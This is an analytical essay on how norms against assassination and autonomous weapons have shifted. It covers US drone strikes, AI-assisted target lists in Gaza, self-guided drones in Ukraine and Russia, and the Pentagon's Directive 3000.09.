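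The administration justifies the attacks by declaring that the United States is in an armed conflict with Latin American drug cartels, much as earlier administrations said they were at war with al-Qaeda. If that were so, killing a trafficker at sea would be an act of war rather than murder or an execution without trial. The attacks also resemble signature strikes, since the military fires at a boat because of what it appears to be doing. But the comparison with al-Qaeda is weak. Congress authorised force against those responsible for an attack that had killed thousands of people in a day, whereas the cartels sell an illegal product. In November 2025, the Daily Herald quoted UN experts who said the attacks "appear to be unlawful killings".

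An even more serious break with the old ban came on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead* (2026) notes that neither state had directly killed a sitting head of state before, and argues that they offered no credible legal basis. The killing matters here regardless of whether drones were used because, as Banka and Quinn point out, targeting a head of state is the clearest possible violation of the ban. By Finnemore and Sikkink's method of looking at excuses, the evidence that a norm is dying is stronger when a government barely tries to justify breaking it than when it tries hard to do so.

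### Half-secrecy

Banka and Quinn set out to explain how the earlier change happened with so little resistance. Most scholars of norms had thought that a government wanting to do something controversial must either hide it or argue for it in public, and that hiding it would eventually backfire. Banka and Quinn think the US government did well by mixing the two, which they call quasi-secrecy. They divide the process into four stages:

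1. The government secretly permits what it used to forbid.
2. Journalists report the new practice, but officials refuse to confirm or deny it.
3. Officials leak favourable details while the programme remains formally secret.
4. If no serious opposition has formed, the government admits the practice and defends it, still choosing which facts to release.

The record fits these stages closely, except that the deputy defence secretary praised the 2002 Yemen strike on CNN. This infuriated Yemen's government, which had agreed to take responsibility for the strike. Officials then said almost nothing on the record for years, and Obama's first press secretary was told not even to acknowledge that the programme existed. But reporters found that officials would talk anonymously when the story was about precision and success. The State Department's legal adviser briefly defended the programme's legality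 in 2010. In September 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, was still joking at Harvard that if the CIA had such a programme, it would surely use it with care. In April 2012 he admitted that the government "conducts targeted strikes against specific al-Qaida terrorists".

By then the news was about ten years old. Banka and Quinn argue that secrecy had deprived critics of agreed facts and of an official to argue with, and that by the time critics had both, most people assumed somebody had settled the matter long ago. In November 2013, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 13 to 2 to make the CIA disclose how many people its strikes had killed or injured, but the Senate removed the requirement after the director of national intelligence lobbied against it. The administration did not publish its own casualty figures until July 2016, and the reaction was muted.

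The account of what officials did is convincing, and Banka and Quinn are careful not to claim that anyone planned it as a strategy. It is less clear how much the secrecy mattered. In the weeks after the September 2001 attacks, a former secretary of state called openly for repealing the ban, and Congress authorised force with a single dissenting vote. Bush might well have won a public debate. The public celebrated when Obama announced in May 2011 that US forces had killed bin Laden, so that killing did not need half-secrecy. Perhaps secrecy mattered mainly for the later, less popular parts of the programme, such as signature strikes and civilian deaths, which an open debate would have brought up early. The boat campaign suggests that a government can now do without secrecy, since the military posts videos of the strikes on social media.

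### Friction between older norms

Großklaus (2018), in *The Intertextuality of Global Norms*, agrees that the taboo on assassination has weakened but thinks that most scholars begin their accounts too late. In an article first published in 2017 as "Friction, not Erosion", he argues that the taboo drew its strength from two larger norms, state sovereignty and liberal values. Sovereignty protected rulers as representatives of their states, while liberal values made killing by treachery barbaric whoever the victim was. The US Army's code of 1863, for example, condemned assassination as a relapse into barbarism and did not mention sovereignty.

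During the Cold War, on this account, governments kept the first reason and let the second lapse. Extradition treaties gave special protection to heads of state. When Israeli commandos killed the Palestinian leader Khalil al-Wazir at his home in Tunis in 1988, the UN Security Council condemned the raid by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The resolution's preamble mentioned al-Wazir's "assassination", which Großklaus overlooks, but the Council condemned the raid as an aggression against Tunisia's sovereignty and territory. Western delegates also spoke about territory rather than how al-Wazir was killed. A ban that rested on sovereignty alone was weak once powerful states began to override sovereignty in the name of protecting innocent people.

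This usefully corrects the idea that armed drones or the September 2001 attacks alone made targeted killing acceptable. Großklaus also shows that the idea of defeating an enemy by killing its leaders moved from nuclear strategy into air-war doctrine, and then into counterterrorism, before armed drones existed. But his account does not easily explain the American ambassador's complaint in July 2001 that Israel's killings were extrajudicial, which is a liberal objection and has little to do with borders. If that objection had lost its force by the end of the Cold War, a senior US diplomat would hardly have relied on it more than a decade later.

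Others doubt the American ban was ever as solid as Banka and Quinn suggest. Luca Trenta, a historian of US covert action, finds that by 1986 the Reagan administration had developed legal and political tools for killing terrorists and the leaders who supported them, despite the ban. *Killing Norms Softly* covers some of the same episodes but takes them as evidence that the ban held, because the government drew back. Both readings are possible. The legal arguments were ready before 2001, but officials were not yet willing to act on them regularly, partly because they doubted the operations would work.

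*Targeted Killing and Assassination* (2022) finds that the prohibitions have not eroded and still restrict how the US government uses force, but that lawyers and officials changed what counts as assassination. The Obama administration defended itself in a similar way. Its attorney general called assassination unlawful and objected to the use of that "loaded term" for drone strikes.

Many people were not persuaded. The ACLU sued repeatedly, and UN human rights officials kept asking for a legal rationale. A former CIA officer said that many colleagues felt they were violating the executive order, whatever the lawyers said. Hart held that a rule exists where people criticise those who break it, and by that standard the old norm had survived among these groups. Their protests forced some disclosures but did not stop the strikes.

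### "Unwilling or unable"

A strike on an armed group abroad is also a use of force on another state's territory, which the UN Charter generally forbids. The problem largely disappears if the local government consents. Pakistan and Yemen consented to American strikes on condition that the United States would not claim them publicly. For cases without consent, US officials have relied on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that a state may defend itself against an armed group on another state's territory if the other state will not or cannot deal with the threat. As a candidate in 2007, Obama said that if there was good intelligence about terrorists in Pakistan "and President Musharraf won't act, we will". The 2013 guidance allowed strikes only if the local government would not or could not deal with the threat.

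Critics object that the attacking state decides for itself whether its neighbour has failed. Bode and Huelss cite the spread of the doctrine as an example of practice setting a standard without meeting the requirements of customary law. Yet the doctrine predates armed drones, and the United States used a version of it to defend its incursion into Cambodia in 1970. Its widest use came after 2014, when the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey relied on similar reasoning to justify attacks on Islamic State in Syria, mostly with crewed aircraft. Other governments, including those of Mexico and Brazil, have challenged the doctrine at the UN. It has gained support among states that use force abroad, but it is far from generally accepted.

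The evidence that other countries copied American targeted killing is also mixed. The United States first borrowed from Israel, since US officials privately admitted that their programme rested on the same legal rationale as Israel's. In August 2015, a Royal Air Force drone killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria, and the prime minister defended the strike in Parliament as self-defence. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, argue that access to drones seems to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states and stretched the meaning of an "imminent" attack. That is plausible for Britain, but *Killing Norms Softly* names only Israel, Britain and France as doing anything similar in those years, on a far smaller scale. In 2011 Brennan claimed growing international support for a broader idea of imminence. A few months later Michael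 Hayden, who had run the CIA under Bush, said that no government agreed with the American legal rationale except Afghanistan's and maybe Israel's.

### What the polls measured

American polls from these years seem to be strong evidence of acceptance. A *Washington Post* poll in 2012 found 83 per cent support for Obama's drone policy. In 2013, Gallup found 65 per cent in favour of drone strikes on suspected terrorists abroad, and another poll, which Bode and Huelss cite, found that 75 per cent of American voters approved of strikes "on people and other targets deemed a threat to the US".

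The wording of that last question strongly influences the answers. Respondents learn that somebody has already judged the target to be a threat, but not who made the judgement, how reliable it was or who else might die. A voter could say yes and still oppose killing unidentified men on the basis of their behaviour. In the same survey, support fell to 41 per cent when Gallup asked about suspected terrorists who were US citizens living abroad. That result is hard to reconcile with Banka and Quinn's statement that majorities held up even when pollsters mentioned American citizens, although polls with other wordings did find such majorities. Because the questions differ so much, the series cannot show whether approval was rising or falling.

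A more basic problem is that nobody seems to have asked comparable questions before 2001, so we can't tell from the polls whether Americans came to approve of the strikes because they got used to them, or would have approved of killing al-Qaeda's members from the start. The polls also cover only Americans. In 2014, the Pew Research Center found that more people opposed American drone strikes than supported them in 39 of the 44 countries it surveyed.

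### Applying the four tests

Practice came more than a decade before the published rules, so the case passes the test of sequence in that respect. But the 1976 ban was already in force, and Bush secretly gave his authorisation before the first strike. Since the practice began with a president's decision rather than a habit among operators, Bode and Huelss's account of routines slowly becoming standards doesn't explain 2001 very well.

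Incremental change better explains what came next. Targeting expanded from a few al-Qaeda leaders to hundreds of lesser figures, and then to people whose names were unknown. This happened in steps that few outsiders could see, and each step made the next look less remarkable. Technology helped, because drones removed the risk to American crews and made success more likely, and worries about both had held back earlier administrations. But technology doesn't explain the whole pattern, because presidents with similar aircraft set quite different conditions for using them.

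American voters and Congress broadly accepted targeted killing by drone, but support was much weaker among international lawyers and foreign publics. Of the four cases, this one has the strongest evidence that accepted practice carried over into later policy. The 2013 guidance started from the existing programme and regulated it, as did each later set of rules. The boat campaign then applied the same armed-conflict framework to a quite different kind of enemy.

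The case gives some support to the fear that autonomous weapons will become acceptable in the same way, since it shows how far officials can stretch a word like "imminent" once a weapon makes that useful. But the public defence of drone strikes relied heavily on human judgement. Officials stressed how seriously they took each decision, and one boasted that the government had more lawyers than Predator pilots. Americans who approved of the strikes were approving, at least in part, of the careful human decisions that officials described, so a government that wanted to let a machine choose targets would need a different defence.

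However, machines had already begun to contribute to the choice of targets. Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records such as who phoned whom and from where. Bode and Huelss point to SKYNET, an American programme that used machine learning to look for suspicious patterns in such data. They argue that an operator can hardly question a result if she cannot follow how the system reached it. It is unclear how often SKYNET's results led to a strike, or how thoroughly analysts checked them first.

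## Strike drones and AI target lists in current wars

In recent wars, software has played a larger part in decisions to attack than it did in the American drone campaign. Some of it runs on small strike drones, which can finish an attack after losing contact with the operator and, in a few cases, also pick the target. The rest runs at headquarters, where it proposes people and buildings to bomb and officers approve the proposals, sometimes very quickly.

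### Munitions that wait for a target

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area for minutes or hours while a sensor, usually a camera or a receiver that picks up radar signals, searches below. Once the operator or the software chooses a target, the munition dives at it and explodes. An artillery crew has to know where its target is before firing, but the crew of a loitering munition needs only a rough idea, because the target can be chosen after launch.

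Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy searches for radar signals and attacks their source, without an operator picking the particular radar. The company's later Harop, which Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020, gives the operator a larger role. It added a camera and a data link, so the operator can watch the video, select the target and call off the dive. But in 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute still counted Harop among the few loitering munitions able to find and attack a target unaided, so its wreckage would not show whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

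The same uncertainty surrounds the most famous report of such a weapon hunting people. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had pursued and "remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and news outlets reported the first use of killer robots. The panel's wording describes what the munition could do but leaves open what happened in any one strike. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* that it is difficult to verify whether the Kargu-2 was in a fully autonomous mode. The manufacturer's chief executive maintains that it cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button.

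### Jamming and the last mile

The typical strike weapon in Ukraine, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, is cheaper and simpler. It is a small aircraft, often a quadcopter, that carries explosives and streams live video to its pilot. The video and the pilot's commands normally travel by radio. A jammer near the target blocks these signals with radio noise, so the link tends to fail as the pilot lines up the hit.

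Ukrainian developers responded with small modules that take over for what crews call the last mile. Each module is a chip with software and sometimes its own camera. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit may need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures rest partly on interviews with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology, and crews often count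 a hit within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. Even a much smaller improvement would be hard for an army short of soldiers to refuse.

The final stretch that a drone can fly without its pilot has also become longer. According to CSIS, the distance at which the software can recognise a target grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. If the link fails as soon as the pilot has marked the target, nobody can call the drone off in that time, even if a bus pulls up beside the target. The pilot still approves every target, but the approval has to remain valid for longer before the strike.

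Both armies have also countered jamming without autonomy. They fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without any radio signal. According to The Strategist, an Australian defence site, Russia turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another, after it lost access to the Starlink satellite network in 2026. Both methods keep a pilot in control, though a cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly. Jamming therefore explains why armies wanted alternatives to ordinary radio links, but it didn't force them to let software choose targets.

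### How far each stage has spread

Drones in Ukraine now operate at three levels of autonomy:

1. The operator guides the drone all the way to the target.
2. The operator marks a target and software completes the attack.
3. People choose an area or a type of target, and software selects the particular object to hit.

Drones were "still mostly flown by pilots" in June 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026).

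Operator-marked targeting is well documented, but nobody has published a reliable count of the drones that use it. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a researcher's caution that the true number may be much higher, and it has certainly grown since. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that hit supply convoys far behind the front. Ukraine makes millions of these FPV drones and tens of thousands of these fixed-wing drones each year, but those totals include drones without AI guidance. Figures for single models tend to come from their makers. For example, a manufacturer's pamphlet cited in *Ukranian Drones* credits a semi-autonomous model called Bumblebee with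 more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025.

Evidence that software has selected targets comes mostly from wreckage. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, April 2026) concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians had found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no equipment for receiving an operator's commands. The drones also flew in groups and seemed to use painted markings to stay together.

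The most closely examined attack took place on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), in the *New York Times*, reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where software was to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall first. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer, which sells for a few hundred dollars, and no antenna. The computer wasn't encrypted, so they could read its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it had learned to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that about six drones flew together and none transmitted a radio signal.

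This is much better evidence than anyone produced for Libya, although nearly all of it passed through Ukrainian officials. *Times* reporters photographed the computers in two drones other than the one that killed the three people. Bondar told the newspaper that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone of this kind. She had written in her April study that V2U attacks were already causing civilian casualties, so "first documented" probably means the first that investigators could trace to a particular drone.

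Ukraine has also moved towards autonomous targeting. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. A stronger claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says that around mid-2024 ten drones cut their own communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. As a drone developer, Kokhanovskyy also stands to gain from the belief that Ukraine's drones were the first to do this.

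The Russian trials had reached Kyiv by December 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck the city on 2 December. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, includes an explanation from Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president. He said that such a drone, when jammed, normally keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that a different program makes it strike wherever it happens to be. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, adds his view that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. It is unknown how many of them choose a target by themselves. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous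 drones*, judged in September that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating at once within a few years.

Drones in Ukraine have largely skipped the veto stage on Sharkey's scale. A supervisor needs a working link to veto an attack, and the jamming that made self-guidance attractive would also cut that link. The crew of an air defence system sits beside it and can switch it off, but nobody can send commands to a drone with no antenna after launch. People can therefore control it only beforehand, by setting its route, its area and the list of objects it will attack.

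### Target lists in Gaza

An army that bombs from a target list has more time to decide than a drone pilot does. The people on the list are often at home or asleep, so the army could take an hour to decide on an attack without putting any soldier at risk. In Gaza, according to the available accounts, these decisions were shorter because there were so many targets.

The Israeli military has said publicly that it uses AI to find targets. In November 2023, its website described a system called Habsora ("the Gospel"), which quickly recommends targets to intelligence analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that the system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

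Accounts of a second system, Lavender, differ sharply. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's inhabitants to rate each person from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Commanders set the threshold for targeting someone, and they moved it. At its peak, the system had marked some 37,000 people.

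About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying data. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in such roles. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

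The Israeli military rejected this description, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and officers to assess the expected harm to civilians in each strike.

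The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A directive can require an independent examination while a unit under pressure reduces it to 20 seconds, and a program that ranks people can also be called a database. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software identified militants. Testimony from six officers with direct experience is substantial evidence that 20-second reviews took place, but it cannot show how common they were across the army or how many strikes followed from them. People also made some of the harmful choices. The officers said that commanders permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on one junior militant.

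### American targeting in Iran

Much less is public about the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Bloomberg reported on 5 March that the US military was relying on AI as a key tool to speed up its operations there. Small Wars Journal also mentions AI-assisted targeting in the war, and says that in current American plans software may help detect, identify or rank targets while a person makes the final decision.

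*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran. Such a link does not show that software caused a particular mistake, since an analyst with an old map can make the same one. None of these accounts gives the number of targets the software proposed in Iran or the time officers spent on each, so there is no Iranian equivalent of the 20-second figure.

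An earlier report suggests that such software can speed up target approval. In 2024 an American targeting officer told Bloomberg that with Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in imagery and other data, he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At that rate, the time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. This may be harmless if the software has taken over work he used to do by hand, such as matching a photograph to a map, but it is a loss if he now has less time to question each target.

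### Approval in form

A brief review can fail even when the reviewer is conscientious. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman whom the software had mistaken for a militant, but not a male civilian who had acquired a militant's old phone, because the check doesn't show whether a man is a fighter. Another 20 seconds with the same information would not help the officer catch that mistake.

Reviewers of a quickly generated target list, like operators of an air defence system in automatic mode, know too little to question the software. They see a name and a rating but not the calls and contacts the rating is based on, and they know little about the person's street or family. To check the result, they would have to look up the raw data, and every minute they spend on one name delays the next.

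An officer who reviews the machine's targets may learn from experience not to check them. If nine names in ten are correct, an officer who always agrees will be right nine times in ten and work much faster than a careful colleague. Mistakes are also hard to discover once the target is dead and the house destroyed. Abraham's sources described superiors demanding more targets, so a careful officer would have looked slow. The Israeli military said the goal of Habsora was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. Engineers could mean by this that the machine should become as accurate as a good analyst, but a busy unit could also reach a complete match by having analysts agree with the machine.

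The problem extends beyond Gaza to Ukraine and Russia, which are both building command networks that collect data from drones and other sensors and offer commanders a choice of actions. Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, says that both sides claim to keep a human in the loop, but that outsiders cannot find out how far this is true. She adds that under time pressure, "commanders often do as AI suggests" (*‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

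### Arguments for and against

Ukraine has a military reason to automate its drones, since it has fewer soldiers than Russia and its drone pilots have become prime targets. CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian officials that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat wherever possible. Drones with autonomous guidance also take less skill to operate. Training on the autonomous features takes between half an hour and a day, so a unit that loses its experienced pilots can keep fighting.

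Supporters of AI target lists argue that no staff could read all the data a modern army collects, and that a militant whom analysts overlook may go on to kill. Some experts go further and would require AI in weapons. They point out that a shell or an unguided bomb hits whatever is where it lands, whereas a weapon that can recognise objects might avoid the wrong ones.

That last argument depends on what the weapon replaces. A drone that can tell a lorry from a house is better than a shell fired at a village, but worse than a drone whose pilot can see a child beside the lorry and turn away. Target recognition also helps civilians only if the people who program the weapon want to spare them. The Zaporizhzhia drone carried code for recognising propane tanks because somebody intended to hit them. Kramer reports that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as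 well as at recruitment centres. The attack would have been just as unlawful with a human pilot, and perhaps as deadly.

The humanitarian objection concerns control as well as accuracy. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that users of these weapons likely won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. A commander who does not know this can hardly judge whether an attack is proportionate. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to armed groups and criminals, which is easy to believe when the parts cost a few hundred dollars. It disputes the claim that new technology makes war more humane, arguing that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought civilians widespread devastation.

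Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, which makes it easier for a government to deny a crime and harder for a court to assign blame. Target-list software, by contrast, can record who approved each target and how long the approval took. An army that wanted to refute the 20-second figure could publish these records with the names removed.

### Necessity and approval

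These weapons and lists came into use before any treaty dealt with them specifically, but some standards already existed. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. Ukraine claims to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions, although its law defines neither autonomy nor autonomous weapons. For Ukraine, then, the test of sequence is whether practice is displacing a standard that officials already claim to hold.

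Most of the steps were small. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov traced Russian development from the Lancet, which had long contained elements of AI, through the V2U to the Molniya, and thought the long-range Shahed would eventually follow. Ukrainian units can fit a guidance module to drones they already fly. But the move from finishing an attack to choosing its target made international news within weeks of the Zaporizhzhia deaths, whereas the theory expects such a change to escape notice. In Gaza, by Abraham's account, the crucial change was an order allowing officers to adopt the AI target lists. That resembles the secret authorisation of drone strikes in 2001 more than a habit growing among operators.

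People can accept autonomous weapons out of necessity without approving of them. A Ukrainian commander may use self-guided drones because piloted ones fail, and still think it wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill. Official statements fit this reading. Kyiv has not admitted the Chasiv Yar test, the maker of the Kargu-2 insists that an operator must press a button before the drone strikes, and the Israeli military says its analysts examine every target. If delegating the choice to machines had become respectable, someone would be openly defending it as right by now. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, called it "a risk for the whole world" while Ukraine was running similar trials.

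But these denials mean only that a human still makes a decision. That decision could be much weaker than before, and the standard does seem to be moving that way. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI systems might eventually outpace people, who would then slow decisions down. He asked how people could keep up with what the systems propose. The question treats human judgement as a delay to be reduced, as we would expect under a procedural norm. A better test will come when the emergency passes. If Ukraine returned to piloted drones once jamming was no longer a threat, necessity alone would explain the shift to autonomy.

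It is too early to say much about carry-over, and the first signs conflict. Small Wars Journal warns that American forces could "gradually normalize" practices that policymakers are still trying to regulate, and calls on the Pentagon to specify when humans may and may not leave the loop. Stop Killer Robots cites the same battlefield reports as a reason to negotiate a treaty immediately. The ICRC now writes that it is no longer a question of whether armies will use autonomous weapons, and seeks to prohibit only the most unacceptable ones, including those that target people. It took essentially the same position in May 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before Lavender's lists, so neither can have led it to limit its demands.

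## The Geneva talks and the US directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then the US deputy defence secretary, signed the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, eighteen months before diplomats first met in Geneva to discuss such weapons. The self-guided drones of the war in Ukraine did not yet exist. An official openly set this standard before much of the practice developed, so rules on autonomy do not always follow use.

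### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop, so the category covers the top two levels of Sharkey's scale. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which may be a "specific target group" such as one formation of tanks. Its software may still find, identify and rank possible targets and steer the weapon to the chosen one. By these definitions, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous, while a Ukrainian drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous.

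Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level may differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of a single weapon. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over one valley for half an hour, knowing what it will attack, could satisfy the directive without anybody seeing the target first.

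The US directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The officials must verify that the weapon attacks only within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or requests more input. They also check for realistic tests against an enemy who is trying to fool the weapon, a display that trained operators can understand, and a legal review. If engineers later substantially change the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon needs another review.

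The deputy secretary of defence can waive these requirements in cases of urgent military need, but not the duty to allow human judgment. A law passed with the defence budget for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

### Lighter rules for older weapons

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend ships, bases and other places with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as the systems fire at objects and not at people. This closely matches Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis. The directive also classes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch, as semi-autonomous, so they need no senior review. It does not cover mines, although a mine explodes without anyone deciding at that moment that it should.

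The rule came before most offensive autonomy, but its drafters took the defensive autonomy of the previous thirty years as given. The written exemption is stronger evidence of carry-over than diplomats' silence about air defence, on which Bode relies. Speed is an obvious military reason for the exemption, but it is also a reason for some new weapons, which still have to go through the review.

The exemption then grew. In 2012 it covered the onboard defence of crewed platforms and the static defence of staffed installations. The 2023 text added the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, and allowed the defending weapon to be elsewhere on a network. The 2012 text had also barred semi-autonomous armed drones from selecting new targets by themselves after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 text omits this rule. The omission is odd, given that it came a year into the war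 in Ukraine, where jamming is widespread, but it may change little, since a drone designed to select new targets by itself would count as autonomous and need senior approval.

Few people outside the field probably noticed the 2023 revision of the US directive on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that year that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy and called it an inadequate response to the risks. Small technical steps toward greater autonomy can evidently happen even under a written rule.

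### A limit or a licence?

Some early news reports described the 2012 directive as a ban or a moratorium. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, disputed this in a 2013 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead*. He read the directive as a signal to contractors that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons, along with a procedure for getting them approved. He also thought the semi-autonomous category was so broad that a company could build nearly everything an autonomous weapon needs, leave a person to confirm the target, and avoid senior review.

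He was right on the first point. The Congressional Research Service still has to correct the belief that American policy prohibits these weapons, and when the revision came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. The second point has also held up well. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. The Altius is perhaps technically capable of operating autonomously, but policy keeps it from doing so.

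The Altius may instead show that the directive restrains developers. The drone still has step approval, which it may not need, and no report has shown the United States fielding an offensive weapon that picks its own targets. The directive has had an effect if Anduril and its customers kept the operator's confirmation to avoid the senior review, but not if they kept it because the software still makes mistakes. Outsiders can't tell which, partly because the Pentagon will not discuss individual reviews. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon. Nobody outside the department knows whether the reviewers have ever refused one. Congress has since required an annual report on approvals and deployments until 2029.

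The US directive permits autonomous weapons under conditions, and its testing conditions look demanding. But it doesn't specify how much a person must do, so somebody has to settle that for each weapon, in its design, training and operating procedures. The directive is a counterexample to the claim that practice always comes before rules, though it is consistent with Bode and Huelss's claim that practice decides what a vague rule means.

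### A yearly revision

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment. The directive still contained that requirement in June, when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require the Pentagon to ensure such judgment. The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder for a later administration to drop than a directive, but it would leave "appropriate" as flexible as before.

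On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by early September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for a review every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The policy had no fixed revision cycle before, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out. The new reviews will tend to loosen the rules, because they start from what the technology has become able to do and the memo's first aim is faster adoption, though an annual review could also be used to tighten them. The memo defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which requires supervision but not approval of each step.

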